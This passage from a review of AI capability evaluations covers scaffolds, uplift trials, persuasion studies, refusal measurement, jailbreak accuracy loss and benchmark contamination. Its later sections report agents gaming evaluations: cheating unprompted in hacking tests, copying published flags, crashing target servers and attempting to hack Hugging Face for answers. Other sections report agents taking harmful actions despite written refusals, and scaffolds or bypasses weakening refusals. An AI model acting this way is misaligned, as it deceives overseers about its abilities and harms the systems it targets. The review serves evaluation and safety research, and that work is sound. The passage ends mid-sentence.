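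### Tools in biology and chemistry

The most direct comparison of models with and without tools in biology comes from *LABBench2* (2026), a set of more than 1,900 research tasks. Laurent, Bou and colleagues ran the same models alone and then with tools, mainly web search and code execution. Tools helped substantially with finding information in papers, patents and clinical trials. They also helped with tasks requiring exact handling of genetic sequences, and brought the models' scores closer together.

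Tools helped much less with other problems. Even with web search, models struggled to get precise records out of specialised databases, and when they found the right paper, they could not always extract the necessary detail from its figures or supplementary files. A tester who runs a model without tools will therefore underestimate it far more on some biology tasks than on others. The tasks cover ordinary research, so the gains may differ in size for weapons work.

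*ChemToolAgent* (2024) found a similar split in chemistry. An agent with chemistry tools did significantly better than the bare model on specialised tasks, but no better on general chemistry questions, where most of its errors came from faulty reasoning. This is only one study of models from 2024, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gap in chemistry today.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human experts on three tasks that combine biology with programming, some of them relevant to misuse. The experts had up to five hours for each task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total. Their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. The agents beat the median expert on all three tasks, although some models refused one of the tasks entirely. The agents did worst on the task for which no published method exists. Liu and colleagues did not run the models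 without tools, so the results don't show how much the tools contributed.

The same study included a small laboratory trial in which a model wrote the control program for a robot carrying out a routine procedure, and a person pasted any error messages back to it until the program ran. The model corrected each error in one try, and all three experiments succeeded. Success rates had been lower in the computer-only tests, even though the agent could have found such errors itself by using a simulator. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work thoroughly. If they are right, a scaffold that required the agent to run the simulator before submitting might have raised its score, though three experiments are too few to measure the effect.

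### Trials of people working with models

When developers assess biological misuse, they mostly want to know what a person could do with a model's help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices worked with several models from 2025, and others had only the internet.

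Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Models alone scored 49% on one set of molecular biology questions and 60% on a set of general research tasks, while novices using models scored 25% and 42%. Many participants tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the best available help from the models. A trial with novices can therefore underestimate what more practised users would achieve with the same models and no new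 scaffold.

People sometimes raised scores too. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. The samples were small, with only ten people completing the written and multiple-choice tasks and 47 others working on the coding tasks.

Physical laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt five laboratory tasks with or without models over eight weeks. Together, the tasks represented a workflow that could be misused. Of the novices with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

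Only nine people finished in all, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the intermediate steps. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters do not explain the weak result.

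Part of the problem was elicitation. Participants got usable instructions for some tasks, but the models often gave wrong answers on a task that depended on exact technical details. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. Using more tokens may do little for someone who cannot judge the answers or lacks practical skill, and mistakes in a multi-day experiment can take days to discover.

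Earlier trials also found little benefit. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. A trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without models. The review suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That fits the two 2026 trials, but the two trials also differed in participants, tasks and the amount of guidance, and both used models that are now more than a year old.

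None of these trials compared people using a chatbot with people using the same model in a better scaffold. They measure how much a model adds to a person's abilities, but not how much more it would add with better elicitation.

### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion have been much larger. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of people a model had tried to persuade with those of a control group.

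The effects of different changes were as follows:

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message, with GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, with open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI, with GPT-4o | 3.5 |
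| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The better prompt raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, a relative gain of 27%. This was more than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in training compute. But prompts based on two techniques from earlier persuasion research, appealing to the listener's moral values and exploring their experiences in depth, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

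Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%. In their successful method, one model generates at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chooses the one it predicts will be most persuasive. They class this as post-training because they trained the second model on 56,283 conversations. However, the model writing the replies doesn't need to be changed, so the method also works as a scaffold with a verifier. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of a much larger commercial model.

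Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller with commercial models because those models give more consistent replies, which leaves less to choose from.

The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared newer models with people. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. They still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI.

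That lead disappeared when the researchers made the models write at human speed and length. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly. Cutting replies to about 55 words and delaying them by about 92 seconds lowered the models' effect by 4.2 points, roughly 30% of the total. A tester who limited replies to the length of a normal text message would have seen no advantage over the coached debaters. Because the restriction changed both speed and length, the experiment cannot separate their effects. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion closely tracked the number of factual claims in a conversation.

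The models also did better when persuasion was measured by what people did. In one test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, there was no detectable effect.

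More persuasive setups were often less accurate in the 2025 experiments. Telling a newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. This may be changing, as a newer chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of its claims passed the accuracy threshold.

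Easy checking does not readily explain the gains in persuasion. A better prompt and longer replies helped considerably, even though a model cannot reliably detect during a conversation whether it has changed someone's mind. Checking seems to matter mainly for gains from repeated attempts, and in persuasion the researchers had to collect tens of thousands of conversations to build even an imperfect check. The samples are large enough to make the main effects convincing, but the participants were paid volunteers in text conversations, and many people would not spend 14 minutes debating politics with a chatbot.

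### AI research

AI research should resemble hacking more closely, since many of its tasks give an agent a score as it works. On RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, the best score kept rising as models made more attempts. METR's researchers had expected the curve to flatten, because the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, seemed far from able to do the work. The curve showed a hint of levelling off between 12 and 20 attempts, but it kept rising when they collected more data.

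joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a post by METR researchers, explains why this matters for a single agent as well. One long RE-Bench attempt usually does level off. But a scaffold could run several shorter attempts one after another, read the score of each and submit the best. The whole sequence would then count as one attempt, and its score would follow the rising curve. Wang and colleagues' results on another machine-learning task point the same way, since a second agent was a better use of six hours than a longer run.

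The post argues that many benchmarks give models too little labour. By "adequate" labour it means letting a model spend tokens until its performance stops improving or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. Three benchmarks illustrate the problem:

- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small model through further training. Several stop after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tend to score higher.
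- On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate research papers, human experts scored about twice as high as the best agent in the original study, but they had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, an agent spends a few dollars at most on a task that might take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

These examples show that the budgets were small compared with human effort, but they don't show how much a larger budget would help. The pattern on PostTrainBench is only a correlation, and models that work for longer may simply be better at the task. The original PaperBench agents stopped improving after a few hours, so giving them as much time as the humans had might not have helped much. joelbkr expects models from April 2026 to make better use of the time, but does not test this in the post. What AISI found in hacking makes it plausible.

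The argument is also strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble a benchmark. An agent can try a hundred ways to make a program faster and keep the fastest. There is no such score for deciding which research question is worth a month of computing time, and RE-Bench does not show whether more attempts would improve that decision. METR's researchers say they do not yet know the limits of using more tokens, but they expect it to help most with large projects that divide into parts and with experiments that benefit from many attempts that each take few resources.

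## Is a higher score a new ability or a bypassed safeguard?

In most of the experiments described so far, models attempted every task. But models often refuse openly harmful tasks, so a user who later gets a higher score on these tasks may have made the model more capable or only reduced its refusals.

### Splitting a score into willingness and ability

A model completes a harmful task only if it agrees to try and then does the work correctly. Its score is therefore a product:

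observed success = P(comply) × P(succeed given compliance)

Suppose a model attempts 40% of the tasks in a test and succeeds on 30% of those it attempts. It scores 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. The score can rise in several ways:

| Change | Complies | Succeeds when it complies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Refusals removed | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Ability doubled by a better scaffold | 40% | 60% | 24% |
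| Both | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Removing the refusals adds 18 points without adding any ability. Doubling the model's ability adds only 12 points, bringing the score to 24%, because the model still refuses most of the tasks. The score alone does not show which change occurred, since a model that was no more skilled than before but complied 80% of the time would also score 24%.

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) scored eight models on 20 web-hacking tasks, also by multiplying each model's skill by the share of tasks it did not refuse. They measured skill on a plainly harmless version of the tasks and refusals on a version that looked like attacks on real websites. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13%. Dividing each score by the share of tasks not refused gives skill levels of about 85% for Gemini and 87% for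 Opus, so nearly the whole difference came from refusals. Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the tasks but scored 2% because it could rarely complete them.

The formula can be inaccurate if a model refuses some kinds of task more than others. If the tasks it refuses are the hardest, its success rate on the tasks it attempts will overestimate how well it would do on the refused ones, and removing refusals in the example would give a score below 30%.

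The effect of repeated attempts depends on whether refusals vary from one attempt to the next. If the model in the example has an independent 60% chance of refusing on each attempt, it has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If it always refuses the same 60% of tasks, ten attempts raise its score only to about 39%. Testers who report pass@k therefore need to know which is the case.

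### Testing a model that does not refuse

The most direct way to measure ability is to test a helpful-only model. It attempts nearly every task, so its score is close to the success rate given compliance. METR similarly classes refusals as spurious failures and says testers should remove them before calculating a score, because a little more training would probably eliminate them.

Later results can then be compared with the helpful-only score, which testers in the example would have recorded as 30% before release. If users later reached 24% with the released model, that would not be evidence that the testers had underestimated it. If users reached 45%, they would have found ability that the testers missed, because a bypass alone cannot raise a model's score above what it achieves when it never refuses.

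This reasoning assumes that the helpful-only model is as capable as the released one. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for that assumption. The researchers made a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refuse mathematics questions, then tested it on social science and the humanities. It scored 84% to 85%, about the same as before the change. Developers' safety training is much more extensive, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

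Only the developer can supply a helpful-only version of a closed model. Nikolić and colleagues asked developers to give researchers access to these versions. Testers who have only the released model must use less direct methods.

### Counting refusals

One of those methods is to look for refusals in the transcripts. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) gave agents openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment, with simulated tools. A judge model checked every message for refusals, because an agent sometimes refused only after carrying out several steps. *SafeArena* (2025) similarly counted refusals for tasks on websites. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models.

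An agent may refuse a request in writing and still act on it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that in 33.6% of harmful tool calls, the model had also refused in writing in the same turn. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), models' behaviour with tools contradicted their text refusals for as many as 66% of the requests they refused in chat. Testing willingness only in chat could therefore greatly underestimate how often an agent would comply.

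The reason given for a refusal also helps show whether a higher score came from bypassing a safeguard. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that cite harm from those that cite missing tools. If a refusal cites the lack of a web browser, the model may comply once it has one, and providing the browser would be ordinary elicitation rather than a bypass.

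A model may withhold help without clearly refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a newer method, safe-completion, which teaches a model to try to give whatever help it safely can. The model's answer may simply leave out the dangerous part, and a tester could mistake the omission for ignorance.

The method used to classify answers can change a study's conclusions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a judge model, then compared the results with those from a simple search for typical refusal phrases. The search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

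### Comparing harmful tasks with harmless ones

Pairing each harmful task with a harmless one of similar difficulty also helps separate willingness from ability. If an agent completes the harmless version but not the harmful one, it probably doesn't lack the skill. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for every malicious task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless ones, so it was about equally competent at both.

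The pairs also help show whether an agent that takes no harmful actions was able to take them. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), the harmless task in one pair is to pay an authorised invoice, and the harmful task is to request a bribe. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Claude Haiku 4.5 took any harmful actions in the paired tests. Gemini had completed all 110 harmless tasks, which suggests that it avoided the harmful ones despite being able to do them. Haiku had completed only 61, so it may have been unable to do some of the harmful ones. Across all models, agents took the harmful action in 271 (about 10%) of the 2,733 pairs in which they had completed the harmless task.

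*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work where the danger was easy to overlook. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session. According to one page, the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and according to another, the hot tub is at 40 °C. In the harmless version, the water is at 32 °C.

When GPT-6.1-sol was set to reason at length, it made the harmful choice in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it reached the step limit. With less reasoning, it made the harmful choice in 3.6% of runs and completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks. A tester without the harmless tasks and the logs would have mistaken the failure to finish for caution.

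Good pairs of harmless and harmful tasks are difficult to design for the most dangerous abilities. A harmless laboratory task may require similar skills to a weapons task but leave out the step that makes the weapons task hard.

### Scaffolds that change ability and refusals together

Splitting a task into parts can help a model work accurately, but it can also make the model more willing to do the task, because no single part may look harmful. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, general-purpose open-weight and flagship models, with reasoning switched on or off, made the harmful choice in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when the relevant facts were on different pages. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The models knew enough to recognise the danger but often did not combine the facts, or did not act on them. The users in these tests had no bad intentions,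 but a helper agent that sees only one part of a malicious task would probably have the same problem.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured both effects of a scaffold with the model held fixed. They put several GPT models into five scaffolds built for scientific work and gave them 50 harmful chemistry requests, with three tries at each. They also tested accuracy on 50 hard science questions. These are the results for GPT-5.2 with plainly worded requests, leaving out one scaffold that hardly changed its harmful answers:

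| Setup | Science questions correct | Harmful requests refused, per try | Harmful answer in at least one of three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 62% | 98.7% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 68% | 84.0% | 20% |
| Biomni | 70% | 78.0% | 24% |
| STELLA | 76% | 95.3% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 28% | 18.7% | 72% |

STELLA improved accuracy without producing more harmful answers. DrugAgent made the model give harmful answers much more often and made it much less accurate. ChemToolAgent and Biomni increased both accuracy and harmful answers, although ChemToolAgent got only three more questions right.

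The refusal rates suggest that the extra harmful answers came mostly from greater willingness to answer. In ChemToolAgent, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful answer in 15.3% of tries and did not refuse in 16.0%. Nearly every non-refusal counted as harmful, as was also true of the model alone. This comparison is rough, because a keyword search counted the refusals while judge models assessed the harm. The judges were also copies of GPT-5.5 rather than chemists, so some answers that counted as harmful may not have worked.

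Lee and colleagues tested five scaffolds on GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in their study. None of them increased how often the model gave harmful answers to plain requests. But when the researchers used an automated method to bypass its safeguards, the model gave harmful answers 2% of the time without a scaffold and between 8% and 30% of the time with one. Switching off the tools in two of the scaffolds removed only a small part of the increase. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which parts of a scaffold weaken refusals.

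A scaffold can also strengthen refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a scaffold that made them consider safety separately and offered refusal as an available action. The scaffold raised both models' refusal rates on harmful tasks from zero to over 90%, and they still completed at least 93% of the harmless tasks. Even scaffolds built for other purposes can greatly change how often a model refuses, as o3's very different refusal rates in the two BountyBench scaffolds showed.

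Some apparent changes in safety occur because a scaffold alters the test. Gringras ran six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two of three scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which split each question among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But this scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on. Changing the question format without that scaffold moved some scores by 5 to 20 points, so the 7.3-point drop does not show that the models had become less safe.

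The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras did not test dangerous abilities, but the result is a reason not to assume that a scaffold will affect every model the same way.

### What a bypass costs in quality

A bypass can make a model more willing but worse at the task. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and define it as

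loss = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy after the bypass) ÷ accuracy without restrictions

They count only the answers the model gives, so remaining refusals do not affect the result. If a model gets 90% of questions right without restrictions and 60% after a bypass, it loses a third of its accuracy.

Answers to dangerous questions are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then tested eight ways to bypass the refusals. The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Bypasses that worked equally often could differ greatly in how much they reduced accuracy, so how often a bypass gets an answer is a poor measure of how useful the answers are.

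These tests used older models, and larger versions of Llama 3.1 did no better than smaller ones at keeping their accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in Anthropic's models. It tested 28 bypasses on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning. More capable models handled the complications a bypass adds to a request better.

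Most of that 7.7% came from one set of questions about multi-step laboratory planning, on which Opus's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. It lost about 6% or less on each of the other four sets. The most effective bypass in the study reduced its accuracy by just 2% on average. Most of the other bypasses do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so their effect on accuracy matters less in practice.

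Bypasses may reduce performance more on agentic tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues applied nine bypasses to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 working on open-ended biology tasks. The model scored 58.6% without a bypass, and the bypasses cut that score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Because the model had no refusals to overcome, the whole drop reflects poorer work. However, the researchers had adapted the bypasses from chat in a fairly simple way, and a determined attacker might find versions that reduce performance less.

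In the earlier example, a bypass that removed every refusal without any loss would raise the score from 12% to 30%. With a 7.7% loss, the score would be about 28%, and with a 40% loss it would be 18%. Testers who lack a helpful-only model and use a bypass instead may therefore underestimate the model's ability, especially on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

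### Why the cause matters

If a bypass raised the score, the developer needs better safeguards. It can add filters, restrict accounts or train the model to refuse more reliably. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking bypasses, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter standard to users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so compliance can depend on who is asking.

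If the score rose because of latent ability, the original risk estimate was too low. Better refusals would still help, but the developer would also have to reconsider who should have access to the model and how well to protect its weights from theft. This is why safety thresholds are usually defined by ability. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for hacking if, among other possibilities, the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model that could do this but always refused would still meet that definition.

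One reasonable objection is that the difference doesn't matter to a victim. A hospital that loses its patient records is harmed just as much whether the attacker bypassed a safeguard or wrote a better scaffold. On this view, testers should focus on what the released system will do. Andriushchenko and colleagues' main score works this way, because an agent loses points both for refusing and for doing the work badly.

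The combined score is a good measure of the harm a system could do now, but a poor guide to how much it could do later. Suppose one model complies with 40% of harmful requests and succeeds on 30% of those, while another complies with 15% and succeeds on 80% of those. Both score 12%. If someone finds a bypass that removes all refusals without making either model less skilled, the first model's score will rise to 30% and the second's to 80%.

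Lee and colleagues warn that as models improve, technical errors are unlikely to keep them safe. If a model complies readily but makes too many mistakes to be dangerous, a better scaffold could make it dangerous without anyone bypassing a safeguard.

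## Which reported gains overstate what a model can do?

A later score can be higher than a pre-release one even if the agent has shown no extra skill and nobody has bypassed a safeguard. The agent may have looked up the answers, or the researchers may have tried many setups and reported the one that scored highest by luck. Correcting faults in the test can also raise the score, by revealing ability that the faults had hidden.

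### Answers in the training data or online

Many hacking benchmarks reuse old competition tasks whose solutions are online. A model may have seen those solutions in training, which is called contamination. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) looked for its effect by entering agents in five live competitions, before solutions existed. They ran three models in two agents, with three tries per task. The agents solved 6.3% of the live tasks on average, against 14.4% of 180 tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Competition ratings suggest the two sets were about equally hard, but the ratings are rough. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate contamination from difficulty.

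When the same model retakes the same tasks, as GPT-4o did in Palisade's tests, contamination alone can't explain a gain. But a new tool can give an agent access to answers it did not have before. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one agent, its score rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use published solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag. In one run, it installed a package that contained every flag in the benchmark. Some of the gain may still be real, since human competitors also search for techniques.

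### Cheating during the test

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers have implemented it. They work at AISI's American counterpart, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and searched its old test logs. They found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known flaws. In the CVE-Bench cases, agents had crashed the target server with generic attacks instead of using the intended flaw.

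An agent can get a high benchmark score by exploiting the scoring system instead of solving the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task. Its makers built it to do this, so the result does not show how often ordinary agents exploit scoring systems.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured how often ordinary agents try to cheat. A monitoring model read the record of each hacking run and labelled any action that was outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand. All five models cheated in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute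 tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the monitor probably missed some cases.

These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI staff read transcripts before publishing capability results, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Asking the models would not have been enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

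How testers score cheating can affect a model's measured capability more than a scaffold does. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Testers using different rules could therefore report time horizons that differ about 24-fold for the same runs. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

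### How agents obtain their flags

An agent can find the hidden string, or flag, without carrying out the intended attack. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced where the flags came from in 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four benchmarks. Two judge models labelled every step in the logs, and the team then checked whether the agent had exploited the target before the flag first appeared. Security researchers reviewed a sample of 92 without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack was demonstrated.

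The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

Counting only the first group lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (Milner and colleagues write these reductions as percentages, but their totals only make sense as percentage points.) This rule is strict because it excludes successes that show real skill, such as solving a code-breaking puzzle by reasoning. The 16.2% is a better estimate of how many successes were doubtful.

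In 151 of the doubtful successes, the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without attacking anything. The agent recalled the flag or looked it up in only 17. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It was largest on InterCode-CTF, at 29.8 points, which is another reason to be cautious about the 95% that Palisade's agent scored there.

Exposed flags can raise both the earlier and the later score, so they may distort the elicitation gap less than they distort either score. But they can still inflate the gap if a larger budget or better search tools help the agent find more of them. A keyword filter would not solve the problem. Milner and colleagues tried to identify doubtful flags from keywords in the command that revealed them, but the filter marked 28.2% of the genuine solutions and 29.0% of the unsupported ones.

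### Picking the best of many setups

Researchers who try many scaffolds and report the best one will tend to overstate its performance, even if no agent cheats. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any of 40 tasks. Their measured scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points

The best of ten such scores averages about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 62% without being any better than the others. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. Real tests can be just as noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, rerunning one setup changed its score by two tasks out of 15.

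The risk of overstating a gain grows when a model repeatedly rewrites a scaffold in response to test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier studies tuned scaffolds on the same tasks they used to report final scores. They tried one such method with three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. In a single attempt, the tuned scaffold scored 69.7% and the original scored 67.6%. Making five attempts with the original scaffold, and using the benchmark's own tests to pick a successful one, gave 82.0%.

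That 82.0% score relied on a signal many users would not have. When the models had to choose among their own five attempts, they scored 72.3%, only about 4 points more than with a single attempt.

A better check is to measure the gain on held-out tasks, which the researchers did not use for tuning. *Raven* (2026) reports that a tuned scaffold raised held-out scores on all seven benchmarks, with the model's weights unchanged. But held-out tasks from the same benchmark share its quirks. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tuned scaffold's gain on software tasks fell from 8.57 points to 3.81 when the researchers changed only the formatting of the task descriptions and the order of fields in tool outputs. A scaffold tuned to withstand such changes kept 10.48 points of its 11.43-point gain. This test had only 21 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

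### When the model or the test has changed

Sometimes the two scores come from different models with the same name, as with the two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested. The old version may be impossible to rerun. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of one experiment because its developer had retired the original version.

Changes to a benchmark can also affect scores. According to Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, so an agent's score could rise between versions because a broken task had become solvable. Repairs can also lower scores. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (ddkang) reports that agents' success rates fell after the benchmark's developers closed loopholes, so comparing scores from the first and second versions could hide a real gain.

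### Errors in both directions

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of scores that were too high or too low. Some agents inflated their scores by copying published answers or changing the code that scored them. But one scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and installing missing software raised agents' scores on a hacking test by 10%.

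Their own case study used τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which more capable agents did worse, and then checked all the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had faults, such as an answer key that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

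Removing 25 faulty tasks from a set of 50 raised the agents' score from 20.8% to 40.0%, but the number of tasks they had solved stayed at about ten because nearly all their successes were on the sound tasks. To someone comparing the old score with the corrected one, the model would seem to have doubled its ability since release.

Using a model to read logs helps, but people still have to check the results. The two judge models flagged 35 and 33 tasks as faulty, compared with 25 in the manual review. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend checking whether a problem occurs in successful runs, because cheating that appears only in failed runs may be worrying but hasn't raised the score.

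### What a benchmark leaves out of a real attack

Even when an agent solves a valid task without cheating, its success may overstate what it could do to a real target, because benchmarks usually guarantee that a flaw exists and often, like AISI's earlier ranges, have no active defenders.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make the broader objection that risk depends on whether a model has an ability, how often attackers would use it and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, helps them reach more victims, needs little expertise or avoids detection. Models could already write convincing phishing emails in 2023, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing that year, perhaps because writing the emails was not what limited attackers.

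Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three models of the time 100 realistic technical questions. The models answered at least 90% of them and were right 33% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because the answers mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill.

This is a good argument against using a benchmark score to forecast damage. It is less reassuring about current agents, because the case study concerned chatbots that answered questions. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves warned that the risk would rise considerably if tools that automate the later stages of an attack became openly available.

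Agents have also found unplanted flaws in real software. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Google's Big Sleep, the successor to Naptime, which found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in a widely used program in 2024. AISI later had several models examine a test copy of its own cloud systems, with the same defences and detection as the live version, and every model found problems worth fixing. Cheating can also reveal real ability. The Decoder reports that OpenAI models tried to hack the AI company Hugging Face to get a benchmark's solution. That behaviour would invalidate a test score, but it is highly relevant to the danger the test is meant to measure.

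These cases show that benchmark skills can transfer to real systems. But finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, so they don't show that an agent could complete a whole attack while a security team tried to stop it.

### How to make a before-and-after comparison sound

Researchers can rule out most of these errors by rerunning the old setup alongside the new one, under the following conditions:

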